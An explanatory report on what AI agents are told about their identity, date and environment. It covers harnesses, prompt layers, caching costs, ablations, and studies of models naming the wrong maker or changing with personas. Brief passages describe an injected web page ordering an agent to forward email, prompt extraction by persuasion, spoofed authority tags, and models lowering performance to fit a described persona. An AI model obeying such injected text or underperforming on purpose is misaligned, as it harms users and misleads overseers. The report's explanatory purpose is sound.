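# What AI agents are told about their identity and surroundings, and what it does for their performance

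## How a language model becomes an agent, and what it starts without

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task ends. Companies use agents to write software, research questions, deal with customers and operate computers. Before an agent starts, the company deploying it usually gives it a written description of its circumstances, such as its name and maker, the date, the tools it has and the limits on them, and the computer it runs on. The agent can often learn more by opening files, running commands or searching the web. An agent's situational knowledge is the true information it has about itself and its circumstances.

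Developers keep supplying these descriptions even though they cost money, since a model has to process every word and someone has to keep them accurate. They may do so because an AI performs better when it knows its situation. If so, developers have a commercial reason to build AI that understands its own position in the world. That understanding is close to what the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith calls strategic awareness in his argument that advanced AI may seek power.

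### The model on its own

A language model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and a fixed procedure for computing with them. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the model is good at predicting the next token (often a short word or part of one) across an enormous body of writing. To get a reply, software converts a text into tokens and the model computes a likely next token, then another, until the reply is complete. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes the facts a model can recite as a side effect of learning to predict text. Ordinary use of the model does not change its weights.

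Training has to stop before a model is released, so the weights contain little or nothing from after the training cutoff date. According to Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5.1*, that model's training data ends in June 2026, it was released on September 1, 2026, and it will stay in service until at least September 1, 2027. Its knowledge was therefore about two months old at release and will be at least fourteen months old when it is retired. Anthropic lists the same cutoff for the successor, Claude Fable 5.2, so a newer model does not necessarily have newer data.

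The model also has no record of its own earlier conversations. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, describes the bare model as answering one prompt and stopping, with no memory between calls. A chat seems continuous only because software sends the whole conversation again each time. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, every request carries the full history, so the total amount of text sent grows with the square of the conversation's length (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth request carries 100,000 tokens, and the hundred requests together carry about five million. Codex saves most of the computing by reusing its work on unchanged text. When the user opens a new session, the history is gone. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude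 Code, starts each session with none of the earlier conversation, although it can load notes that it saved before.

A request and the model's reply must together fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Current Claude models have room for a million tokens, which Anthropic's tutorial equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. An agent's window holds the conversation, the contents of every file it reads and the output of every command it runs. When space runs short, software replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, which can leave out early instructions.

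The context window usually starts with the system prompt, which is written by the company or developer running the model. Models give some parts of their input more weight than others. In OpenAI's scheme, as Bolin describes it, system text ranks highest, followed by text from the developer, then the user, then the model's own earlier replies. A real prompt has several layers and authors, but the model receives it all as one sequence of tokens.

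### From text to action

A model can write a command to delete a file, but it needs other software to run it. This software, called a harness, builds the model's prompt, carries out its actions and returns the results. Some people call it a scaffold, and the two terms have no settled definitions. A Hugging Face employee who heard many explanations of them at a 2026 conference complained that the explanations were never consistent. Companies that sell coding agents mostly use "harness" for everything in the agent except the model.

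The division of labour between model and harness matters for situational knowledge because much of an agent's situation depends on the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, of model and harness. The model M contributes language understanding, reasoning and proposals for action. The harness H determines what the agent can observe, which actions it may take, where it keeps lasting records, and how its work is checked. These can change between deployments while the model's weights stay the same.

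The tool call links the two. It is a structured request from the model for the harness to run a command, a search or some other function. The harness first gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary words and a set of blanks to fill in. Codex's main tool, for example, has blanks for a command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. To use the tool, the model outputs the name and the filled-in blanks instead of an answer in prose. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which receives the tool's description and result but never its code.

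The choice of harness can change an agent's score a great deal. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, collected results on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Agents using Claude Opus 4.6 passed between 58.0% and 81.8% of the tasks, depending on the harness. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the range was 13.9% to 37.6%. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the 81.8% from the published code, and the 37.6% came from their own harness, which they tuned on the same 89 tasks. The spread is still large, but it is unclear how much of it comes from facts about the agent's situation, since harnesses also differ in their tools, their handling of errors and the way they check finished work.

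### One task, step by step

Anthropic's developer documentation includes a worked example in which a user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file auth.ts contains TypeScript code, and the tests are short programs that check whether that code behaves as it should.

The harness first assembles the model's input from the system prompt, the tool definitions and the user's request. In Codex, the input would also include the agent's permissions and a few lines naming the current folder and the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The model replies with a tool call to run `npm test`. The harness runs the command and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model then requests the contents of auth.ts and its test file, and the harness adds both to the model's context window. Next, the model requests an edit to auth.ts and a second run of `npm test`. All three tests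 now pass. The model reports the fix in a sentence, and because this reply contains no tool call, the harness treats the job as finished.

Any of these calls could have failed. If the user or a setting forbids an action, the harness returns a refusal instead of a result, and the model usually tries another approach or reports that it can't continue. The developer can also limit the number of turns. A limit of two would have stopped this run after the model found the bug but before it made the edit.

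The information in this example came from three sources. The user supplied the name of the file. The agent learned of the three failures, and the code that caused them, only by running the tests and opening the files. It knew the command `npm test` from training, since many public documents mention it as the usual way to run tests in projects of this kind. But the agent was guessing that the command would work on this computer. If the project had used a different test program, or if npm had been missing, the first result would have been an error message and the agent would have needed at least one more step.

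### Three sources of situational knowledge

An agent can get a fact about its situation from training, from its prompt, or by looking for itself. Anthropic's tutorial draws the same distinction for knowledge in general. Training is close to useless for many situational facts, partly because the data is old, but also because the same weights run on many computers at once, in different folders and under different rules. However recent the training, no single answer to "which folder am I in?" could be right for every running copy. Training can still teach a model what such situations tend to be like.

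| Fact | From training | From the prompt | By looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's date | A lower bound, from the training cutoff | A line giving the date | Run the `date` command |
| Current folder | Where people commonly keep projects | A line giving the path | Run `pwd`, which prints the path |
| Installed software | What such computers usually have | A short list | Ask each program for its version number |
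| What it may change | General custom | A statement of the rules | Try an action and read the refusal |

Makers can train a model to know facts that are the same in every deployment. Anthropic does this with the definitions of a few common tools, such as the one for running shell commands. It trains its models on thousands of successful runs that use those exact definitions, and reports that the models use these tools more reliably than equivalent tools written by developers.

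When a fact is in the prompt, the agent has it from the first step and doesn't have to detect that it is missing. But the fact takes up space in every request, and it can go out of date while the agent works. If the user moves to another folder partway through, for example, Codex adds a message with the new folder. It leaves the old message unchanged because editing earlier text would discard the saved computation. Claude Code similarly adds a note when a file the agent has already read changes on disk.

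Checking its surroundings gives an agent current information, but takes an extra step and adds text to the context window. The model also has to recognise that it should check. A model that takes the year of its training data for the present year has no obvious reason to run `date`. Anthropic reports that Claude is more likely to search and check before it answers when its effort setting is higher.

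Information from one source can also reach the agent later through another. For example, an agent may learn by trial and error how to run a project's tests and save a note about it, which the harness then places in the prompt of the next session.

### What an ablation shows

The fact that designers include something in a harness is weak evidence that it helps. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives an example from the company's own work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as its context window filled up, so engineers had the harness clear the window from time to time. When they used the same harness with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the problem was gone and the resets had become "dead weight". A line in a prompt can stop being useful in the same way, and nobody will notice unless they take it out.

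An ablation is an experiment that runs the same tasks with the same model, with and without one component. Lee and colleagues ran one on a system in which an agent writes better harnesses for another model, varying what the agent could read about earlier attempts. When it had only the code and scores, the median harness it wrote reached 34.6% accuracy on a text-classification task. Adding written summaries of the attempts raised this only to 34.9%, while access to the full logs raised it to 50.0%, so the summaries were a poor substitute for the logs on this task.

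The method depends on changing one thing at a time. An engineer at Anthropic wanted to simplify a harness for building whole applications and first cut it back drastically. The results got worse, and it was hard to tell which of the missing parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time gave clearer answers. With Claude Opus 4.6, the harness didn't need its scheme for dividing work into short stages, but the agent built applications with fewer features when it had no planning step.

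Results also vary by chance, because an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. On TerminalBench-2, the harness that Lee and colleagues found for Opus 4.6 scored 76.4%, against 74.7% for the hand-built one it started from, a lead of about one and a half tasks out of 89. A difference this small in an ablation is weak evidence unless it comes from many repeated runs.

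Deleting a situational fact from the prompt does not always prevent the agent from learning it, which complicates ablations. If an experimenter deletes the line that gives the current folder, a capable agent will run `pwd` and carry on. Its success rate may not change at all, even though it could hardly work without knowing the folder. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of being told the folder, which here is one saved command. To measure the benefit of knowing it, the experimenter would also have to stop the agent from looking it up, or put a false folder in the prompt and see how much goes wrong.

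## Who writes an agent's prompt and how it is put together

The model's maker, the company deploying the agent, the people working on a project and the user may all write parts of an agent's prompt, and the harness adds other facts. Outsiders can see only part of what most commercial agents receive, and an experimenter can't test a line by removing it without knowing that it is there.

### How outsiders know what the prompts contain

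Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude chat apps in an online archive that goes back to July 2024. Willison (2026) reports in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that, as of April 2026, no other major AI company did this for its chat products. The archive has large gaps, some of which Anthropic describes on the index page, *System prompts*. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, but not the versions it uses in other chats. Updates to these prompts do not apply to the API (application programming interface), which other companies' software uses to access Claude, so a business that builds its own agent on the API has to supply up-to-date facts itself.

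The published prompts leave out the descriptions of Claude's tools. When Willison asked the model to list its tools, it listed 23. In September, Willison (2026) reported in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Claude Fable 5.1 could recite rules for ending abusive conversations that were missing from its published prompt. The model said the rules came from blocks of text that the app adds for particular features. That is plausible, but a model can be wrong about its own input. Anthropic publishes no prompts for Claude Code or for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, so the published prompts mostly cover chat.

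OpenAI's Codex gives a better view of an agent, because OpenAI publishes the harness code, including the prompt text, the rules for assembling it, and the date of each change. On January 12, 2026, OpenAI removed a duplicate description of the agent's permissions from the message about the computer, according to a copy of the file *gpt-5.1-codex-max_prompt.md*. On February 26, another change added the date and time zone, according to *Agent IDE*, another copy of the code. The code does not show the whole prompt, because OpenAI's server adds its own system message. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Model Spec* (2025), its public rules for how its models should behave, that outside developers may not know such messages exist.

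Claude Code runs on the user's computer, so a user can record what it sends. Zechner (2025), in *cchistory*, altered the program to save every request, then ran each version from 1.0.0 to 1.0.67 with the message "hello". He had to run the program because it fills in parts of the prompt as it starts. By comparing versions, he found that Anthropic had stopped including a list of all the project's files. The software team Piebald has continued to track the prompts, and by June 2026 it had collected 515 pieces of them. A recording contains exactly what one version sent in one session, but not anything Anthropic's server might add afterwards.

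Leaks vary more in quality. Around the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released Claude Code's source code. *How Claude Code builds a system prompt* (2026) uses that code to list every piece of the system prompt and when the harness includes each one. Leaked chat prompts, such as the copy of Fable 5.1's prompt discussed in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026), are weaker evidence because people can extract a prompt by persuading a model to recite it, and the model may skip or invent lines.

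These sources leave little doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI routinely describe an agent's situation to it. In the leaked code, Claude Code's system prompt has 28 pieces of text. The harness always includes eight of them, including the description of the environment, and adds the other 20 only under certain settings. One mode removes the model's name from the description. Outsiders know much less about companies that publish neither their prompts nor their harness code.

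### The layers and who controls them

The model's maker writes the top layer. In a chat app this is the core prompt, and OpenAI may also add a system message when another company uses its models through the API. The business deploying the model, which OpenAI calls the developer, writes the next layer. A shop, for example, might use it to describe its products and to stop the agent from mentioning other shops. The harness adds the tool definitions, its own settings, and facts about the computer. Context files, such as AGENTS.md, contain what the people on a project want every agent to know. The user's message usually comes last, and it can include text added automatically. The version of Codex that runs inside a code editor attaches a list of the open files and any text the user has selected, according to OpenAI's *Codex Manual*.

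The order on the page can differ from this order of authorship. By Bolin's account, the first request in a Codex session has the following parts:

| Part, in order | Who controls it | Role |
|---|---|---|
| System message | OpenAI's server | System |
| Tool definitions | Codex, OpenAI's API and add-ons the user connects | Separate field |
| Base instructions | OpenAI, unless the user substitutes a file | Separate field |
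| Sandbox limits and rules for asking permission | Codex, following the user's settings | Developer |
| Extra developer instructions (optional) | Whoever edits the settings file | Developer |
| Personal and project instructions (optional) | The user and the project's members | User |
| Current folder and shell | Codex | User |
| The request | The user | User |

A message's role does not always match the person who wrote it. Someone who uses Codex on their own computer can write developer-level text in the settings file. A context file has the same rank as the user's own messages, though a stranger may have written it if the user downloaded the project from the internet. Codex also sends the current folder as a user message, although no user typed it. This fits the *Model Spec* definition of the user role, which also serves as a catch-all for data the model needs.

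OpenAI notes that a model used through the API cannot determine whether there is an end user separate from the developer.

### Which text prevails

OpenAI trains its models to settle conflicts between instructions by rank. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* gives every instruction one of five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules come only from the *Model Spec* and its detailed policies, and no message can override them. Guidelines are defaults that even an implied request can override. For example, a user's request that the model talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing.

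The model should first collect every instruction that might apply. It should then discard any that conflict with a higher level, that a later message at the same level replaces, or that look like mistakes. Codex generally places more specific instructions from context files after general ones, so a rule for one subfolder overrides a rule for the whole project, and the user's request, which comes last, overrides both. Tool output has no authority by default. If a web page contains an order to forward the user's email, the agent should treat it as part of the page's text and not follow it.

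OpenAI has since revised these rules. In the October 2025 update, it clarified that a model may sometimes treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority, when this fits what the user wants. The August 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", but no change to the ranking. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a further update on October 29, 2026 covered subjects including human intent, oversight and memory.

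A ranking of instructions does not settle disagreements about facts, so the agent has to weigh the evidence. Suppose the harness's message names one folder as the current one and the command `pwd` prints another. The message has user authority and the command's output has none, but a sensible agent would believe the output because it is newer and comes directly from the computer.

A tag alone is poor evidence of who wrote the text inside it. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published prompt dated November 9, warns that users can put text in tags at the end of their messages and claim that it comes from Anthropic. The prompt tells Claude to be cautious about such text, especially if it encourages behaviour that conflicts with Claude's values. In Claude Code, however, the harness itself puts real reminders in tags inside tool results and user messages.

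Most conflicts between instructions are more ordinary. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff read records of their own work with Claude Code and found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". It adds that Claude usually worked out what the user wanted but had to think harder to do so.

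### A coding agent's prompt, field by field

*Claude Code System Prompt* reproduces the full prompt used with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as of December 9, 2025, with blanks where the harness fills in local facts. The prompt opens with the agent's job, helping with software engineering, and a rule about which security work to accept. It then gives the help command, an address for feedback and directions for looking up Claude Code's documentation. The agent should consult that documentation when a user asks what it can do, so the prompt does not need a full description of the product.

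In a section on tone, the agent is told that its output will appear on a command line and that its answers should be short. Long passages follow with rules for planning, editing code and choosing tools. They also explain text that the harness may insert later. For instance, users can set up small programs that run whenever the agent takes certain actions, and the agent is told to treat messages from these programs as coming from the user.

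Most of the local facts are together in the later part of the prompt. There is a slot for the tools that the agent may use without approval. The environment block has five fields:

- the working directory, which is the folder the agent starts in
- whether that folder is a repository for git, a program that records successive versions of code
- the platform, meaning the type of operating system
- the version of the operating system
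- today's date

After the block, the prompt lists the model's name and exact identifier, its knowledge cutoff of January 2025, and the name of the newest Claude model. It ends with the state of the git repository and a warning that this is a snapshot from the start of the conversation and will not update.

The section on tone in this prompt states that the agent's output appears on a command line, but a later section states that the agent runs inside VS Code, a code editor where file references should be clickable links. Anthropic evidently wrote the general text for the command line, and the harness added the editor's section without removing the earlier line. The model can probably infer that the more specific statement is correct. Still, the conflict shows that when a harness assembles a prompt from separate pieces, it can give the agent a wrong fact about its situation, even if each piece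 was right for the product it was written for.

By July 2026, Anthropic had cut over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for newer models such as Claude Opus 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The company says it removed rules of conduct, examples and repeated directions for using tools, and moved its guidance on code review into files that the agent opens when it needs them. It does not list the environment block among the cuts. Keeping it would make sense, because a better model can infer a good style from the surrounding code but still has to be told the date and operating system or look them up. The result comes only from Anthropic's own tests on coding and covers the cuts as a whole, so it does not show the effect of removing any single line.

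### Why changeable facts come late

Claude Code and Codex both put most facts that vary between sessions after the text that stays the same. The main reason is prompt caching, the reuse of computation saved from earlier requests, which Codex relies on in long conversations. A model's computation for each token depends on the tokens before it, so the provider can reuse saved work only up to the point where a new prompt first differs from an earlier one.

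The match has to be exact. Bolin describes a bug in which Codex lost the cache because it listed the tools from the user's add-ons in an inconsistent order. Adding a tool partway through a conversation or switching to another model also loses the cache.

The leaked Claude Code source contains an explicit marker that lets the provider share the stored computation for the general part of the prompt across sessions. Seven pieces of general text come before the marker, and the other 21 pieces, including the environment description, come after it. If the user's folder came first, almost every session would start differently and there would be little to share. Anthropic's chat prompts follow the same pattern, with the slot for the current date and time only a few lines from the end.

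### What a block of facts costs

Take a 500-token block of facts in a task of 50 steps. The harness sends the block 50 times, which makes 25,000 tokens. Prices differ between models, so assume $5 per million input tokens and a 90% discount on text from the cache. Without caching, the block costs 12.5 cents over the whole task. With caching, the first request pays full price for the 500 tokens and the other 49 pay a tenth:

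500 + (49 × 500 × 0.1) = 2,950 full-price tokens, or about 1.5 cents.

At twice the price per token, both figures double. A company running a million such tasks a day would pay about $125,000 a day for the block without caching and $15,000 with it.

The block can also save money by sparing the agent some work. Late in a task, with 30,000 tokens of history in the cache, one extra step costs 1.5 cents before the model writes anything, so a block that saves one such step per task pays for itself. If the conversation grows by 1,000 tokens at each step, the input for all 50 steps costs about 86 cents with caching, and the block would also cover its cost by preventing one failure in every 58 tasks. Because these thresholds are low, a company may have good reason to include the block even if it makes little difference to most tasks, so the practice is only limited evidence that the block helps.

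Putting a fact in the wrong place in a prompt can cost far more than the fact itself. If a clock line that changed at every step sat above 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool definitions, those tokens could never be read from the cache, and sending them 50 times would cost $5. With the clock at the end, sending them would cost about 59 cents.

List prices do not reflect all of the provider's costs. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) calculates from measured speeds and hardware rental prices that serving three open models with a context window of 256,000 tokens instead of 16,000 made each generated token 3.6 to 7 times as expensive. This is a reason to keep an agent's whole context short, but 500 tokens make little difference at that scale.

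### Four products compared

Belcak and colleagues ran many of their experiments on mini-swe-agent, a minimal harness that anyone can use. Its system prompt describes how to go about software work, and the first user message contains the task. The model then runs one command at a time. They mention no separate description of the computer, so the agent would have to learn about it by running commands. The table compares mini-swe-agent with three commercial products.

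| | Claude chat apps | Claude Code | Codex | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Published prompt for Opus 5, November 2026 | Captured prompt, December 2025 | Open code and OpenAI's account, early 2026 | Researchers' description, 2026 |
| Identity | Model, related models and products | Role, model name and identifier | Name and model family | None described |
| Date | Yes | Yes | Since February 2026 | None described |
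| Computer | Nothing in the core prompt | Folder, git state, operating system | Folder and shell | The agent can look |
| Permissions | Features the user can switch on | Tools that need no approval | File and network limits, when to ask | None described |

The commercial products give their agents different facts because the agents do different work. People ask a chat app about the company and its products, so Anthropic includes model names and company news in its chat app's prompt. It has to keep these details current. For example, Anthropic listed Fable 5.1 as an available model in the Opus 5 prompt of October 30, 2026, and replaced it with Fable 5.2 in the prompt of November 9. Claude Code and Codex change files on someone's computer, so their prompts describe folders and permissions instead.

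Results with mini-swe-agent are only weak evidence that agents can do without most of this information. Belcak and colleagues used it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported in public software projects, where an agent needs to know less. Researchers have already prepared the computer and put the right project on it, and a fixed set of tests decides whether the agent has succeeded. There is no user whose other files the agent might damage, and today's date rarely matters. Belcak and colleagues were studying the length of the context and did not compare mini-swe-agent with a harness that supplies more facts, so their results don't show how much a description of the computer would have helped.

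## The agent's name and maker

Claude's chat apps, Claude Code and Codex all tell the model its name. Models often get their own identity wrong when they aren't told it. But most of an agent's work doesn't depend on its name, so developers may include the name for reasons other than performance.

### What an identity line contains

Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting best practices*, includes a two-sentence example that names the assistant as Claude, its creator as Anthropic and the current model as Claude Opus 5.5.

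The chat apps use a much longer version, which also covers other models and products. The July 24 prompt published in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes the exact names that software uses to call each model, and presents all this as information "in case the person asks". In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) compared the prompts for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they differed only in the information about the model and one full stop.

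Some of the text deals with cases where giving only the model's name would confuse people. When a user switches models partway through a chat, the new model receives everything the old model said about its own name and training cutoff. Anthropic explains in the prompt that such statements may still be accurate. When a user has chosen Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's software also sends some questions on sensitive topics such as cybersecurity to Opus 5. This happens in less than 5% of sessions on average. The prompt describes it so that Opus 5 can explain why the user is not talking to the model they picked. By November, Anthropic had extended the notice to Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

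Other lines assign the model a role. In one example from Anthropic's guide, the model is a coding assistant that specialises in Python. A company can also invent a character, for example by having Claude answer a shop's customers as "Robin". A single opening sentence may truthfully state what the model is, describe its job and give it a fictional name.

### Why a model may not know its own name

A model's training text contains a lot about ChatGPT and other well-known assistants, and little or nothing about a product its maker has not yet announced. If the model continues the words "I am an AI assistant developed by", the most likely next word may be the name of a famous company.

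Training data also includes text that other models wrote. Some of it comes from chats that people posted online, and some comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers. If those answers include statements such as "I am ChatGPT", the new model can learn to make them too.

Developers can correct this with further training on examples that give the right name, but they may choose the name late. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5's knowledge is reliable up to May 2026, about two months before the date of the published prompt. The company's name is easier to teach because it stays the same across models. When Willison asked Claude Opus 4 through the API, without a system prompt, what model it was, it gave the names Claude and Anthropic but no version.

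Sometimes one model has two names. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model, with extra safety measures on Fable. The next pair has the same arrangement, according to Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). If the weights are identical, training can't teach the model a name that is right in both products, so the harness has to supply it.

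### How often models name the wrong maker

Early interest in models that misidentify themselves came from suspicions of copying. Users found that answers from Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, seemed to name OpenAI as its developer, and some concluded that it was ChatGPT under another name. iFlytek blamed similar training data. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) then tested 27 models on 77 questions about their identity and found that seven misidentified themselves. The test was strict, since one wrong answer was enough to count a model as confused. Spark was not among the seven, so iFlytek had evidently fixed the problem.

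Li and colleagues also compared the confused models' writing with that of other models, using measures such as how often each used different parts of speech. The styles differed, so the researchers concluded that the confused models were inventing their identities and were not copies. The difference in style is reasonable evidence against simple relabelling, but it doesn't rule out distillation, since a model could pick up another model's name from that model's answers without matching its style.

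Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, questioned 41 models in January 2026 and found that 11 of them, or 27%, named the wrong developer. They did not count a model that gave the right company but the wrong version. Asking again in different ways showed how firm the errors were:

- Six models never named the right developer.
- Two were sometimes right.
- Three corrected themselves when the questioner pointed to details of the service they were running on.

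One model, StepFun's Step3, named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI as its maker depending on how the question was worded. The most common wrong answer was OpenAI, which five models gave, followed by DeepSeek and Anthropic with four each. These smaller counts are somewhat uncertain because the breakdown includes a model from Morph, a company that does not appear in the list of 41.

It is unclear how many of the 41 models had an identity line. Zheng and colleagues reached them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and assumed without checking that each had a system prompt. Many probably had none, since the prompts that companies write for their own chat apps generally don't apply to requests sent that way. If so, the 27% mostly measures what models know from training and is little evidence of whether identity lines work.

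*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, August 2026) has a clearer set-up. Krishna and Jain wrote the system prompts themselves and never named the model in them. In most, they described it only as a helpful assistant. They asked each of 16 models 12 indirect questions, or nine if the model couldn't read images, and held ten separate conversations for each question. In one question, the user imagines a museum exhibit about the model and asks who would be listed as its developer on the label. In another, the user has forgotten which model this is and needs the right website to manage a subscription. If the model was evasive, another AI asked up to three follow-up questions, each more direct than the last. A third AI then judged the whole conversation.

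Models directly claimed a false identity in 0% to 82% of their conversations. MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest rate, which rises to 96% if hedged and role-played answers also count. For Qwen3.5-Plus, the two rates were 74% and 92%. GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B were all near zero.

An ordinary user would probably see fewer errors. Krishna and Jain chose indirect questions because they expected models to do adequately when asked outright. The judge also marked an answer as wrong if it contained both a false claim and a true one. Krishna and Jain checked some verdicts by hand and found that the judge was sometimes inconsistent in separating direct claims from hedged ones, so the 82% is less certain than the 96%.

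Newer versions made direct false claims much less often. The rate fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suggest that the makers improved their training but could not confirm it. These drops, along with the models whose rates were near zero, indicate that a model can learn its maker reliably without a line in the prompt. Adding that line is still the simpler remedy, particularly for version names, but Krishna and Jain did not test how many errors it would prevent.

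### What the line is for

Anthropic's guide gives developers two reasons to include an identity line: so that Claude identifies itself correctly in their application and uses the right model names in code. It does not list better reasoning or fewer mistakes in Claude's work as reasons. The guide discusses roles separately and recommends them for focusing the model's behaviour and tone.

Correct answers about a model's name and maker matter to companies because users ask. Willison thinks asking a model about itself is still mostly a bad idea, but considers it sensible to give the model a few details because people will ask anyway. A wrong answer can send someone to the wrong company. When a user once asked how to connect to Spark's service, Spark gave a link to OpenAI's developer site. In a survey of 208 people by Li and colleagues, confusion about identity reduced trust in a model more than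 logical errors or inconsistent answers did, especially for education and professional work. The participants reacted to written scenarios, though, and people may behave differently with a tool they otherwise find useful.

For branding reasons, a business that builds its product on another company's model may instead want the agent to use the product's name and not mention the supplier. Claude Code has a mode that leaves out the model's name. In such cases the company prefers an agent that has less information about itself, or at least less to reveal.

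Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact with people so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Neither law requires the agent to know its version, and an on-screen notice can meet much of the requirement. A prompt that gives the agent a human name and life story makes compliance harder, so a careful company would also instruct the agent to admit that it is an AI.

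Code is the one case where the name directly affects the quality of an agent's work. Suppose a user asks an agent to build an app that summarises customer emails. The app has to call a language model using the model's exact identifier. An agent working from memory is likely to pick a model that was common in its training data, which may be outdated or no longer in service. It also can't safely guess a newer model's identifier, because the format varies. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 was `claude-opus-5`, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001`, which ends in a date. Anthropic therefore suggests a line that gives a default model and its exact identifier.

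This gain is real but has little to do with self-knowledge. The agent needs to know which model the app should call, which may not be the model the agent runs on. If the user wanted Claude in the app, an agent built on GPT-6.2 Astra would benefit just as much from being given the correct identifier for Claude.

### Whether a stated identity improves other work

Most of the experimental evidence concerns roles. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 of them, from lawyer and ecologist to mother and boss, on 2,410 multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics. It compared each role with a prompt that contained only the question, using models from four open families. No role produced a statistically significant improvement overall; most made no detectable difference, and some made performance worse. Roles that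 matched the subject, such as a lawyer for legal questions, did better than those that didn't, but only by about 0.4 percentage points.

Their list of roles included "AI assistant" and "AI language model", which accurately describe the systems they tested. AI roles as a group did slightly worse than roles from work and school, such as boss, so there was no sign that a true description helped more than a false one.

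For most questions, at least one role led to the right answer, so choosing the best role in hindsight raised accuracy a great deal. But an unsure model given 162 attempts at a four-option question will often choose the right answer under some role by luck. Most methods for picking a good role in advance did little better than choosing at random.

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) got somewhat better results for expert roles. They tested nine open models on 27 tasks with about 21,600 questions in total. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the role helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. Llama-3.1-70B gained the most. When the prompt made it an expert in each question's particular area, it improved in 37% of tasks and got worse in none. When the prompt gave Gemma-2-27B very narrow expertise, it got worse in 22% of tasks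 and improved in half as many.

Details that should not matter often did. The team added lines such as "Your name is Gustavo" or a favourite colour, and in the worst cases accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. Names had a significant effect on Llama-3.1-8B in 59% of tasks. But the scoring exaggerates the problem, because for each task Luz de Araujo and colleagues reported only the worst of 12 names. Suppose that no name had any real effect and that they tested each one separately at the usual 5% level. If the tests were independent, at least one of the 12 would still look significantly worse in about a quarter of tasks:

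1 − 0.975¹² ≈ 0.26

The 59% is well above that, and a regression on all the names and colours, not just the worst, also found a significant drop. So the harm is probably real, but the typical name does much less damage than the headline figures suggest. Larger models were no less sensitive. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant details helped only models with at least 70 billion parameters.

These results do not directly apply to a line such as "The current model is Claude Opus 5.5". "You are a lawyer" is false of a language model, and if it works, it works by steering the model towards the kind of text that lawyers write. A true identity line gives the model a fact, which can help only when the answer depends on it, and the answer to a geometry problem does not. "Your name is Gustavo" resembles an identity line more closely, but the name is an invented human one, so the harm it did is better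 evidence about personas like "Robin" than about true model names.

If a prompt wrongly gave a strong model the name of a weak predecessor, the model could also conceivably imitate the predecessor's poorer answers. Models can evidently lower their performance to match a description. In the larger Llama and Gemma models that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested, accuracy often rose with the level of education given in the prompt, so a model playing an uneducated person did worse than one playing a graduate.

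A direct test would compare performance on the same tasks with the model's true name, a weaker model's name, and no name. Neither persona study did this. Both also used single questions and models that are now well behind the best, whereas an agent takes many steps and may have other ways to learn what it is. If scores were the same with the true name as with no name, but lower with the false name, developers would have good reason to make sure any name they give is accurate, but not to expect that adding one would improve performance.

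## The date and the passage of time

The date affects what an agent searches for, which software it installs and how far it should trust what it learned in training. It therefore matters more often than the agent's own name, which the agent doesn't need for most of its work.

### The year a model assumes

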